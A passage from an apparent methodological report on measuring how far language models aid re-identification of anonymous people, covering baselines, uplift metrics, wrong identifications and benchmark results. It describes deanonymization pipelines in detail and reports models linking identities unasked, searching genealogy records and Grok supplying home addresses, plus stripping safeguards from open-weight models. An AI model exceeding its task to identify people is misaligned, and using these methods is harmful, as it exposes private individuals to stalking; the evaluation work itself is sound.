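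Models behaved similarly in a test described in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which asked them to locate the homes of anonymised Twitter users from a week of their posts. The task required only a place, yet the models regularly tried to work out who the users were. Two models took a surname from a user's post in memory of a grandmother and searched genealogy or surname records for it. To test for accidental re-identification, an evaluator can set ordinary analysis tasks and count how often the model names someone, or tries to, without being asked.

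### The comparison

A worrying result may lack a baseline. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Dupré describes giving Grok the names of 33 private people and getting current home addresses for ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. Because the names were known, Grok was providing help a stalker could use rather than re-identifying anonymous people. Dupré acknowledges that online databases already hold such addresses, and Sherman (2026) suggests old personal websites and public social media pages as other possible sources. We can't tell how much Grok added unless someone looks up the same 33 names with a search engine.

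The right comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Comparing the model with a search engine shows what language models have changed for an unskilled attacker, and comparing it with classical linkage software shows the same for an attacker who can program. Comparing it with the previous model isolates the effect of one release. Comparing it with the best open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, shows how much re-identification the developer could prevent by restricting the new model. The risk that a release adds beyond existing alternatives is called marginal risk.

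The choice can change the answer completely. In one of the experiments in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, the attacker had 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The strongest attack, a model reasoning at high effort about a shortlist of candidates, reached 54.2% recall at 90% precision and 45.1% at 99%. Its advantage over three weaker attacks, in percentage points of recall, was:

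| Weaker attack | Advantage at 90% precision | Advantage at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize attack, adapted to jobs, cities and skills | 54.1 | 45.0 |
| Embedding search, which turns profiles into lists of numbers and finds the closest | 27.9 | 40.7 |
| The same shortlist and model, with low reasoning effort | −0.8 | 9.1 |

Depending on the comparison, an evaluator could honestly report that high-effort reasoning adds 54 points or nothing. The adapted Netflix attack found only about one person in 987, and a classical method designed for this material might do better. None of the three comparisons includes a person using a search engine, as a stalker without a language model would.

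Sometimes a new model adds little because freely available ones are already good enough. In Anthropic's Twitter test, always guessing New York City missed the user's home by a median of 727 km. The company's best model, Claude Mythos Preview, missed by 20.1 km, while the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 missed by 26.4 and 31.0 km. Anyone who could run an open-weight model could get almost all of the improvement over the simple guess, so Anthropic has little reason to think that restricting its newest model would protect these users. Anyone planning to publish such posts should still be concerned, because free models can already estimate where the writers live.

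The test measured attribute inference rather than re-identification, and Anthropic suspects that the limits on web search held the stronger models back. Anthropic's best models were clearly ahead on other tasks. Mythos Preview's median error in locating photographs was 37 km, compared with 385 km for Kimi K3. In linking simulated social media accounts, Kimi K3 roughly kept up on easy and medium cases but fell behind on hard ones, so an evaluator who tested only easy cases would conclude that the newest models add almost nothing.

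Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large total change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker without a language model reaches 5% recall and each of six successive models adds four points. Recall would rise to 29%, but each evaluation would show an increase of only four points. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small marginal risks can build up in this way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a "slippery slope", especially for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. One remedy is to compare every release with a fixed baseline that involves no language model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach, first estimating the risk without language models and then the amount they add.

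Which freely available model makes a fair comparison depends on the attacker. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A stalker usually lacks these, while a state has them. However, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The fair comparison for a stalker is therefore the best unrestricted model that someone without technical training could use on the day of the test. For a state, it is the best open-weight model of any size. In both cases the evaluator should test a version that does not refuse, because an attacker would choose one.

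The gap between closed and open models may also be short-lived. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research estimating that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If re-identification follows the same pattern, restricting a new model would delay the spread of its re-identification ability by about a year at most. That could still give a platform time to limit bulk downloads of its users' posts.

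An evaluator should report at least two comparisons, one with the best method that uses no language model and one with the best freely available model, because no single comparison answers every question. Developers have also used more than one comparison when measuring other dangers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company released its weights. The modified model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, but in biology it was possibly slightly ahead of existing open-weight models, so either comparison alone would have been less informative.

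### Three measures of uplift

Each of the following measures suits a different attacker. In all of them, the subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means with whatever the evaluator compares it to.

**Difference in recall at fixed precision:**

*R*₁(*P*) − *R*₀(*P*)

where *R*(*P*) is recall at precision *P*. This is the extra share of matchable people whom the attacker can identify, so it suits a state or a broker going through a whole dataset. It is also steadier than a ratio when the comparison method almost always fails. In the LinkedIn experiment at 99% precision, the best attack found about 445 people and the classical one found one, a ratio of 445. A second lucky match for the classical attack would have halved the ratio but changed the difference by only a tenth of a percentage point.

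The attacker's tolerance for error should determine *P*. A broker might need 90% precision, while a stalker who can check guesses in person could make use of 50%. Precision falls when many targets have no match in the candidate pool, so both attacks must be tested on the same mix of targets with and without a match.

**Ratio of cost per correct identification:**

(*C*₀/*n*₀) / (*C*₁/*n*₁)

where *C* is the total spent, including on failed attempts, and *n* is the number of correct identifications. Both attacks should again run at the same precision, or the cheaper one may simply be more careless. In another experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, agents searched the web for the people behind 338 Hacker News profiles and correctly identified 226, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. That works out at roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. If an investigator charged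 $150 per profile and identified half of them at the same precision (invented figures), each success would cost $300 and the ratio would be between 50 and 200. For a fraudster, this can matter more than recall, because an attack becomes worthwhile once a correct match costs less than it earns.

**Change in success for people of a given skill level:**

*S*₁(*k*) − *S*₀(*k*)

where *S*(*k*) is the share of assigned targets that people of skill level *k* correctly identify within a time limit. Suppose that novices improve from 4% to 31% with the model and trained investigators from 35% to 44%. The increases are 27 and 9 points. An average over two equal groups would be 18, which describes neither group and hides the more important result, that novices with the model nearly match investigators without it. This is the measure to use for a stalker. It requires a trial with human participants, who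 must be free to abstain and must know that wrong answers count against them.

### People wrongly identified

In January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. People on X asked Grok to "unmask" the agent, and the face it generated began to circulate with a name attached. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the name's origin was unclear and that at least two men with that name, neither connected with the shooting, became targets of online anger. Image software cannot recover a face from behind a mask, so it makes up the missing details. The invented face gave people a false reason to think they had found the agent, regardless of where the name came from.

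Recall counts only correct identifications, so it ignores victims like these. Holding precision fixed does not solve the problem, because the number of wrong identifications grows along with the number of correct ones:

wrong identifications = correct identifications × (1 − *P*)/*P*

If two attacks on 100,000 matchable people both have 90% precision, one with 0.1% recall names 100 people correctly and about 11 wrongly, while one with 45% recall names 45,000 correctly and 5,000 wrongly. The second attack does far more harm to people who had nothing to do with the data. If its precision were 99% at the same recall, it would name about 455 people wrongly.

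Evaluators should report wrong identifications as a separate count. Subtracting them from the correct ones would make an attack look less harmful when it had hurt more people. Someone wrongly named as the author of another person's posts couldn't have prevented it by posting less or deleting an old account, and may find it hard to prove they didn't write the posts. In Dupré's test, about a dozen of the 33 requests returned details of people other than the one named, which could lead a stalker to the wrong person's home.

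### A specification for an invented survey

Suppose a hospital group wants to publish 6,000 staff responses to a survey about working conditions. It has removed names and exact dates, but each response still gives an age band, job type, site and years of service, along with a paragraph in the person's own words. The most likely attacker is a manager who wants to know who wrote a particular complaint.

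The specification below is a proposal, and all its numbers are illustrative. It sets precision at 90% because a test of this size cannot measure 99% reliably. With fewer than 100 identifications, one mistake brings precision below 99%. The test will also miss small effects. If an attack correctly identifies 30 of 300 matchable people, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 7% to 14%.

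| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | How much easier does the new model make it to find out who wrote a response? |
| Main attacker | A manager without technical training who has an hour per response, knows the department and can question staff afterwards |
| Second attacker | An outside analyst who wants a summary of the complaints and no names |
| Auxiliary data | A directory of 9,000 staff, their public professional profiles, and a page of notes on each department such as a manager might know |
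| Targets | 400 responses from volunteers who agreed to the test; evaluators delete 100 of the writers from all the auxiliary data, so that the correct answer for those responses is to abstain |
| Ground truth | A list linking responses to volunteers, which someone outside the test team keeps |
| Comparisons | Managers with a search engine and a spreadsheet; the best classical linkage method; the previous model; the best freely available model that a manager could use, in a version that does not refuse |
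| Main outcome | Difference in recall at 90% precision, over the 300 responses whose writers are in the directory |
| Other outcomes | Ratio of cost per correct identification; change in success for managers and, separately, for trained investigators |
| Wrong identifications | Number of staff wrongly named, with a separate count for the 100 responses whose writers are missing |
| Accidental identifications | Number of times the model names or tries to name a writer in 1,000 ordinary requests for summaries |
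| Fixed before the test | Scoring rules, the results that would lead the hospital to change the release or the developer to add safeguards, and a date for deleting all proposed matches |

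## Testing models on tables of records

The hospital survey mixes columns with free text. Tables made only of columns are easier to test, because researchers have been building record-linkage benchmarks for decades and classical software already runs on them. Researchers built most of these benchmarks to help organisations merge files or catalogues, so an evaluator has to check how closely each one resembles an attempt to identify people whose names are missing from the data.

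### Where the ground truth comes from

Some benchmarks are lists of record pairs that people have labelled as a match or a non-match, and a matcher has to reproduce those labels. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) contains 755,540 labelled pairs from sanctions lists, registers of politicians and company registries. In 284,808 of these pairs, both records describe people.

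Other benchmarks use invented people. A program generates names, birth dates and addresses, copies some of the records, and adds spelling mistakes or scanning errors to the copies. FEBRL3, a popular example, has 2,000 originals and 3,000 copies, according to Binette and Steorts. The correct matches are known exactly, but the errors may be unlike real ones. *Understanding Housing and Homelessness System Access by Linking Administrative Data* (2025) describes fixing this by drawing the errors from real records that people have linked by hand. Staff who did the linking noticed that differences of up to three characters were mostly typing errors, while longer ones seemed deliberate, because clients gave different details to different services. If a generator adds only typing errors, the data won't include people who are trying not to be recognised.

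Some synthetic datasets are based on real people. Historical 50K, one of the benchmarks in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026), starts from historical figures in Wikidata, so a language model could score well by recalling facts about them from its training data instead of linking the records.

Voter lists contain real people's records, including the errors in them. *Privacy-Preserving Linkage of Distributed Datasets using the Personal Health Train* (2023) explains that every voter on North Carolina's public list has a unique number. An evaluator can hide the number, have a matcher look for a voter from one year's list in a later one, and then use the number to check the answer.

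Most research on matching records with language models uses shop listings or citations instead. Abt-Buy, a standard product dataset, has 1,028 matching pairs and 8,547 non-matching ones, according to *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025).

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose two files list the same 10,000 people. Pairing every record in one file with every record in the other gives 100 million pairs, of which only 10,000 are matches. A program that always answers "no match" is correct for 99.99% of the pairs but identifies nobody.

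Researchers therefore usually report F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but it depends on the mix of matching and non-matching pairs in the test. Suppose a matcher finds 95% of true matches and wrongly links one non-matching pair in 1,000. On a benchmark with 100 matches and 900 non-matches, it makes 95 correct links and about one wrong one, a precision of 99%. On the full 100 million pairs, which include 10,000 matches, it would make 9,500 correct links and almost 100,000 wrong ones, a precision of about 9%. In practice precision falls less than this, because most pairs of records from different people have little in common and are easy to reject.

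Benchmarks can also have too many matches. Blocking had already removed the easy non-matches from the pairs that Smith and colleagues published, leaving a set in which 77% of pairs were matches. A program that always answers "match" gets an F1 of 0.87 on it. A more realistic test for re-identification gives the matcher one record at a time and a full candidate pool to search, and includes records of some people who are not in the pool.

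### Matching products and matching people

The best recent comparison is by Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*. He tested two Fellegi-Sunter programs, Splink and fastLink, against two methods that use language models. One of these, fuzzylink, asks GPT-5.2 to label a selection of pairs and trains a simple classifier on its answers. The other, Dasanaike's own EnsembleLink, uses small open-weight models to shortlist candidates and rank them, together with ordinary measures of spelling similarity. The scores are F1, in percent:

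| Task | fastLink | Splink | fuzzylink | EnsembleLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 2,000 voters who had moved among a million voters | 96.7 | 97.4 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Pairs of product records | 72.5 | 76.9 | 91.7 | 76.4 |
| The same product task with more errors added | 64.0 | 50.3 | 89.3 | 75.4 |
| Names in six languages, matched to their English forms | 5.5 | 3.7 | 66.6 | 75.9 |
| Summaries of US bills, matched to the bills | 0.1 | 0.1 | 95.5 | 94.8 |

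The language models added essentially nothing when linking voter records, although the methods had only names and birth years to use. GPT-5.2 raised F1 on product records by 15 points over Splink, and by 39 points when the records were messier. An evaluator who ran only the product tests would have wrongly predicted that language models help a lot with linking voters.

Product matching depends heavily on knowing what words mean. A language model has learned in training that "PS4" and "PlayStation 4" are the same console, which a spelling comparison cannot detect. But knowledge of language cannot settle whether two records of a John Smith born in 1971 refer to the same man. That depends on how many such men there are, which Fellegi-Sunter weights already take into account. The standard product datasets have also been public for years, and *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues,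 2026) acknowledges the concern that models may have memorized such data in training, which would inflate their scores.

Language models can still help with people whose names appear in different forms. In a controlled test on voter records, Dasanaike altered one thing at a time. Splink and fastLink scored four to six points higher than EnsembleLink on nicknames, but only EnsembleLink still worked well when first and last names had swapped columns or when the names were in Cyrillic. An attacker could fix swapped columns by cleaning the data, but different scripts are harder to handle. Converting names in six languages to Latin letters and then comparing spellings gave an F1 of only 35. *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution* (Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil, 2026) trained a language model specifically to match names in Indian identity data, where inconsistent transliteration is one of the main difficulties.

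Language models did much better than the older software on sanctions records, which have similar problems. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 99.0% for GPT-4o and 98.2% for an open-weight model small enough to run locally. The rules already found 99.4% of the matches, so nearly all the improvement came from rejecting false ones. For example, the rules scored two people on a Pakistani list at 0.98 because they shared a name, although they had different fathers and identity numbers. Smith and colleagues did not compare the models with Splink, and a third of their pairs are matches that the system had created automatically, which raises every method's score. Many of the people are also politicians, whom a model may recognise from its training.

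Dasanaike's voter test also measured whether each method declines to make a link when the correct record is missing, by removing that record for 400 of the 2,000 voters. Splink linked 8.8% of those 400 to somebody else (about 35 people), EnsembleLink 6.5% (26), fastLink 1.8% (7) and fuzzylink, which uses GPT-5.2, 1.0% (4), although all four methods had F1 scores between 95 and 97. GPT-5.2 may therefore be slightly better than the classical programs at avoiding links to the wrong person, but the difference from fastLink is three people and could be chance.

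All of these tests use records that include names, but an attacker usually has to link records without them. Fewer results exist for tables without names. *Exploring the Complexity of Real‐World Health Data Record Linkage* compares ways of linking a cancer registry to insurance claims when the two have few fields in common. Fellegi-Sunter linkage failed because it gave the pairs very similar weights. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method trained on known links, did best, with 77% precision and 81% recall. The paper did not test a language model, which would probably have struggled too because a few codes and dates give it little to interpret.

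Fellegi-Sunter software therefore remains a sensible baseline for tables with names. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), which used Splink in 1,458 simulated linkage scenarios, reports that the method still generally performs best in comparisons. For tables without names, the evaluator should also try a trained matcher, at least when the attacker could plausibly get some known links to train it on.

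### Training data, cost and blocking

Attackers rarely have known links to train on, which gives a general language model an advantage over a trained matcher. *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023) compares GPT-4 with Ditto, an older and smaller language model that needs thousands of labelled pairs. GPT-4 did about as well or better without any. Ditto's F1 fell by 36 to 56 points when it matched products from a dataset it had not trained on. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 1,215 training runs on products, publications, books and films. Models that write out an answer did no better on most datasets than models that only output a score, but they adapted better to a new dataset. The advantage of not needing labelled pairs disappears against Fellegi-Sunter linkage, because that method can also estimate its weights without them.

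Price used to be a serious obstacle. In *AnyMatch* (2024), running GPT-4 cost 3,899 times as much as running a small model trained for matching, and GPT-4 was only slightly better. Blocking makes a large model affordable. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching* (2024) lists prices of $0.15 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-4o-mini and $2.50 for GPT-4o. Assuming a pair of records takes 200 tokens, reading all 100 million pairs from two files of 10,000 people would cost $3,000 with GPT-4o-mini or $50,000 with GPT-4o. If blocking leaves 20 candidates for each person, the cost falls to $6 or $100.

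Newer methods need the expensive model even less. All of fuzzylink's runs on the voter data cost about $2, because it sent only some of the pairs to GPT-5.2. EnsembleLink has no model-provider fees, and it searched a list of a million voters for 1,000 people in about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. It also needs no blocking key, which removes a common source of missed matches. That did little for accuracy on the voter list, where the blocking keys for Splink and fastLink had kept the correct record for nearly every voter.

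Language models may help more by saving labour. In *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (Steiner and Bizer, 2026), GPT-5.2 set up a complete linkage system. It matched up the columns, standardised their values and labelled examples to train conventional record-matching software. The resulting matchers averaged an F1 of 0.937, compared with 0.894 for ones that graduate students had configured by hand, and each of the three projects cost about $10. The records described games, companies and music, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the system would match records about people. But an attacker would have to do the same preparatory work on files about people, and a test that starts with clean, aligned tables doesn't measure this kind of uplift.

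### The Netflix attack with agents

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether a model can take over the skilled part of an attack. Besides experiments on search logs and interviews, they repeated Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings with language-model agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The agents ran on GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 and could open files and run code but not search the web.

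Ko and colleagues drew three random samples of 1,000 Netflix users. For each target, they took two, four, six or eight ratings from the person's record. To make this information less reliable, they changed half the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days in either direction. They gave the agent the altered ratings and dates along with the 1,000 anonymous records, and it had to find the target's record. They instructed it in plain language to compare the films, ratings, dates and overall patterns. They ran the classical attack on the same data, with a setting for how many days apart two dates could be and still count as a match.

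The table gives the percentage of targets correctly linked, with the spread over the three samples for the agents:

| Known ratings | Classical, 14 days | Classical, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 ± 0.7 | 97.3 ± 3.5 |
| 6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 ± 3.8 | 93.1 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.8 ± 2.2 | 97.3 ± 2.8 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 79.2 ± 5.0 | 53.3 ± 19.2 |

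Every method scored close to the maximum with eight ratings, and GPT-5 had almost no uplift over the classical attack. GPT-5 was clearly ahead with two ratings. The paper's abstract compares its 79.2% with the classical attack's 56.0%, but the attack's 21-day setting is a fairer comparison because about a third of the altered dates were more than 14 days off. GPT-5 scored 19 percentage points higher than that setting, a *U* of 1.3. Claude 4.5 scored below both classical settings, but its results varied so much between samples that it may be no worse.

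Ko and colleagues examined the failures and found that Claude 4.5 often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 broke ties using weaker clues such as how close the dates were. This is a plausible explanation for GPT-5's lead, but the scoring also favours a method that always guesses, because every target was in the pool and a wrong answer counted the same as no answer. The classical attack gives no answer when the match is too close to call, which can only lower its score in such a test. Some of GPT-5's lead may therefore come from guesses that an attacker could not have trusted. The results do not include the number of wrong links, so readers cannot use them to calculate recall at fixed precision.

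The experiment does show that an attacker no longer has to understand the 2008 algorithm or write a program. A short description of what to compare was enough for the agent to reproduce the results of a well-known research attack. A competent programmer gains little from the agent when several ratings are known, because Narayanan and Shmatikov published their method in full, code for it is easy to obtain, and a programmer could write it in an afternoon. Someone who cannot program may gain a great deal, but the experiment had no human participants, so it did not measure how many such people would have succeeded with a spreadsheet or an older chatbot. The instructions also named the features to compare, which a novice might not have thought of.

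The task was also easier than a real attack in two other ways. First, each pool was much smaller than the original Netflix data, which has about 480 times as many people, so fewer strangers would fit two vague ratings. The agents could write code to search the full file, but Ko and colleagues did not test whether GPT-5 would keep its lead on it. Second, the known ratings came from the target's own record, as in most of the 2008 experiments, so the agents did not have to find them.

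### InferLink and accidental linkage

Ko and colleagues also built a benchmark, InferLink, to find out when models link people and whether they do it without being asked. Each case has two invented tables of ten records, one with identified people and one anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, three that give broad context and two with rarer details that point to the person. Each table also has four columns that the other lacks.

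Ko and colleagues made pairs of tables that share one of three kinds of clue. Intrinsic clues describe the person, such as what they buy and how often they ask for refunds. Coordinate clues concern time and place, such as when someone starts work or enters a restricted area. Hybrid cases mix the two. They made 20 pairs for each kind and used each pair with three requests, for a total of 180 instances. In the first request, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In the second, the user asks the model to find anyone who appears in both tables. In the third, the user gives a customer's number and asks for that person's anonymous record.

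Adding up the three kinds of clue gives the number of correct links out of 60:

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business question | 24 | 8 | 46 |
| Find anyone in both tables | 29 | 51 | 55 |
| Find a particular customer | 43 | 51 | 59 |

(The paper gives two different figures for o4-mini on one set of hybrid cases, so its 29 may be 31.)

The first row matters most because the user had not asked the model to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 still linked the right person in about three-quarters of the cases, while GPT-5 did so in about one in eight. GPT-5 could make the links, since it found 51 when asked, so its lower figure reflects how it approached the question. The kind of clue also mattered. During ordinary analysis, GPT-5 linked none of the 20 hybrid cases and five of the 20 coordinate ones. When asked to find a particular customer, it linked 19 of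 20 intrinsic cases but only 13 of 20 coordinate ones, mainly because it refused five. Ko and colleagues suggest that tracking a specific person's times and places looks more like surveillance. These figures are imprecise because each group had only 20 cases. A result of 16 out of 20, for instance, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 94%.

This is good evidence that the accidental attacker is a real concern. The people are invented, so the models could not have recognised them from training. But the rate in everyday work could be much lower, because Ko and colleagues chose only tasks that nobody could complete from one table alone and scripted the conversations to elicit a guess about identity. For example, the most direct way to find out whether reviewers spend more is to match reviewers to customers, so the question pushes the model towards linking them. Many ordinary requests,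 such as a summary of one table, don't push the model to link people.

InferLink is a much weaker test of skill. Two tables of ten records form only 100 pairs, and one of them is always a match. Someone could probably find it by sorting both tables on the rarer columns. Ko and colleagues did not run a classical baseline on these tables, so the results don't measure uplift.

Tests on small tables also underestimate how often a model would make false matches. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a given combination of the five shared values. In a ten-row table, the chance that any of the nine other people has the same combination is under 1%. Among 10,000 other people, about ten would have it, and the model would need other evidence to choose among them or would have to abstain. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they left out near-duplicates of this kind. An evaluator could extend InferLink by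 keeping its three requests, using tables with thousands of rows, and including some pairs of tables with nobody in common, where any link would be an error.

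## Testing models on matching free text to a fixed pool of people

Forum posts and reviews have no columns for a linkage program to compare, so someone must first read the text and pick out the identifying details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* tested whether language models can do this for thousands of people. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues gave their system a target's profile and a fixed pool of candidates, and it had to pick the matching candidate or abstain. (Their web-searching agent had no fixed pool.) A fixed pool lets evaluators score every answer and run several methods on the same data, but it doesn't test whether the system can collect the candidates' posts itself.

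### The four stages

The system follows the plan of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack, with language models doing most of the work:

| Stage | With language models | In the Netflix attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | A model reads a person's posts and writes a short profile of identifying details, such as job, city and hobbies | Not needed, because the ratings were already in a table |
| Search | An embedding model turns each profile into a list of numbers, and the candidates with the closest lists form a shortlist | A formula scores every record, giving rare films more weight |
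| Reason | A model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate | None; the attack takes the top-scoring record |
| Calibrate | A model rates how convincing each match is, and the system reports only matches above a cut-off | The attack reports a match only if the top score is far ahead of the second |

An evaluator can run each stage with and without a language model and measure how much recall changes. This shows which stages produce the gain, which matters when deciding whether to restrict a new model. Small embedding models are freely available, so any gain from the search stage would remain even if a developer withheld its best reasoning model.

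The experiments don't isolate the first stage in this way. To match Hacker News accounts, the classical method used jobs, cities and skills that a language model had already extracted from their posts. An attacker without a language model would have had to extract those details some other way, so the comparison measures only how much language models help in the later stages.

### Two sources of ground truth

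Unmasking real anonymous users would harm them, and evaluators could seldom check the answers. Lermen and colleagues used two substitutes.

The first is people who identify themselves. Some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, link to their LinkedIn page in their public biography. The researchers had a language model remove names, web addresses and account handles and replace unusual project names with general descriptions, but leave in institutions, places, interests and the names of colleagues. The system then had to find the LinkedIn page that each user had linked to.

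People who publish their identity have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal, so recall is probably higher on their accounts than on accounts whose owners want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept this but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, so a guess is likely to be correct in any setting. That doesn't follow, because precision also depends on the number of correct guesses. At the 99% setting, their best attack made about 445 correct guesses and four wrong ones on 987 targets. If it found only 1% of a more careful group of the same size and still made four mistakes, about ten of its 14 guesses would be correct, a precision of 71%.

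The second substitute is to split one person's posts into two profiles and test whether the system can match them. Evaluators can do this with thousands of people, including ones who have never revealed who they are. However, both profiles reflect the habits of one account, while someone who opens a second account to hide may avoid their usual subjects. The selection rules add to the bias, and neither dataset represents someone who posts twice from a throwaway account. The split by time included only users with at least 200 comments over three years or more, with at least 100 in each half. The split by community included only users who mentioned at least one film in both halves.

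### From LinkedIn to Hacker News

The LinkedIn test had 987 targets and about 89,000 candidates. At 99% precision, recall was 0.1% for the classical attack, 4.4% for embedding search and 45.1% for search followed by high-effort reasoning.

The figure for search represents about 43 people, and a single mistake among that many correct answers brings precision below 98%, so the result depends on where the method's first confident mistake falls. At 98% precision, recall was 16.1% for search and 50.0% for reasoning, a gain of about 34 points. Reasoning adds most when the attacker needs to be nearly certain. Its exact recall is also uncertain, because Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% at 99% precision with the full pool in their analysis of pool size. Both figures for reasoning are far above search alone. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

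The classical attack was better at finding people than its 0.1% result suggests. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of targets, or about 50 people, but its scores could not reliably separate those matches from the wrong ones. A person checking the top-ranked accounts by hand, as record linkers do in clerical review, might have recovered some of them. The language model in effect reviewed its own shortlist, but the classical attack's matches were not reviewed.

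### Reddit users split in two

Lermen and colleagues tested an attack on 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in the main film community and in at least one of five smaller ones during 2024. The attack had to match each person's posts in the main community to their posts in the others. A language model first turned the posts into lists of films, with approximate dates and ratings guessed from the tone. The attack matched only 8.5% of people at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, while the classical attack matched none at 99%.

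Recall depended heavily on how many films a person had discussed in both places:

| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Nearly half the people had only one film in common between their two lists, which explains much of the low overall figure. But even ten or more shared films were far less revealing than eight ratings had been in the Netflix attack, where the known ratings came from the target's own record. On Reddit, both lists came from posts that people had written in different places, seldom with a numerical rating. This is a reason to distrust high success rates from tests in which the evaluator creates the auxiliary data from the record to be matched.

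The split by time gave much better results, because the profiles drew on at least 100 comments in each half, about any subject. The system received the earlier comments of 5,000 people and had to find their later comments in a pool of 10,000 profiles, half of which belonged to other people. The researchers deleted a year of comments around each split so that the two halves would not discuss the same news. Recall rose with each stage:

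| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical attack, using the communities each person posted in | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning over a shortlist of 15 | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| The same, plus calibration | 67.3% | 38.4% |

For calibration, a smaller language model repeatedly judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible. After 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, the system had ranked all the matches and could report the most plausible ones first. At 99% precision, this added 18 points of recall, while reasoning over the shortlist had added only four. Most of the improvement over search therefore came from ranking the matches by plausibility. An evaluator who scored only whether the first guess was right would have missed that improvement.

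Ranking matches against each other requires many targets, so this method suits a data broker or a state better than a stalker. It also doesn't always improve recall. On the film data, recall at 99% precision was 0.7% with ranking and 3.1% with the confidence scores from the reasoning stage. This may be because the ranking used a weaker model than the one that produced those scores.

### Larger pools

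A pool of 89,000 is large for an experiment but small compared with the membership of a major platform. Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller pools to see how quickly recall falls. At 90% precision they found:

| Candidates | Search alone | Search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 47.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.3% | 63.2% |
| 89,000 | 26.6% | 55.2% |

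Recall falls because a larger pool contains more strangers who resemble the target. Some of them push the right account off the 100-account shortlist used in this test. Others look similar enough that the system would report them by mistake, so it needs a higher cut-off to keep precision at 90%, and that cut-off also rejects some correct matches.

The researchers fitted a straight line to the results for reasoning:

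recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log10(*N*)

where *N* is the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine points. The line predicts 45% recall among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. For search alone, it predicts 12% among a million and nothing among ten million.

These predictions are uncertain because a line that fits pools of up to 89,000 may not fit larger ones. Rocher and colleagues give the example of a method whose accuracy falls from 99% among 100 people to 80% among 1,000. A straight line would predict 61% among 10,000, but their model predicts 21%. They tried several simple curves on real results, and all produced large errors, some too high and some too low. Even their own model had a typical error of about 10 percentage points when forecasting the accuracy of machine-learning methods in pools ten times larger, and 23 points in pools a thousand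 times larger. Going from 89,000 candidates to 100 million is a more than thousandfold increase.

How quickly accuracy falls as the pool grows also depends on the type of evidence. Rocher and colleagues forecast that a method that recognises authors by their writing loses accuracy quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, while one face-recognition system would still identify 62% of people among the world's population. Their model can't show which pattern the LinkedIn attack will follow, because it assumes a method that always answers, whereas recall at fixed precision allows abstention. The LinkedIn attack's recall has declined gently so far. The forecast for the Reddit time split, about 35% recall among a million candidates, is less well supported because it rests on only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000.

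Pools of the same size can also differ in difficulty. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave language models the title and abstract of a scientific paper and five possible authors, one of them correct. They then kept the fewest names whose combined probability, according to the model, reached 50%. The last column below is a calculation from their figures, showing how often a random list of the same average length would include the author:

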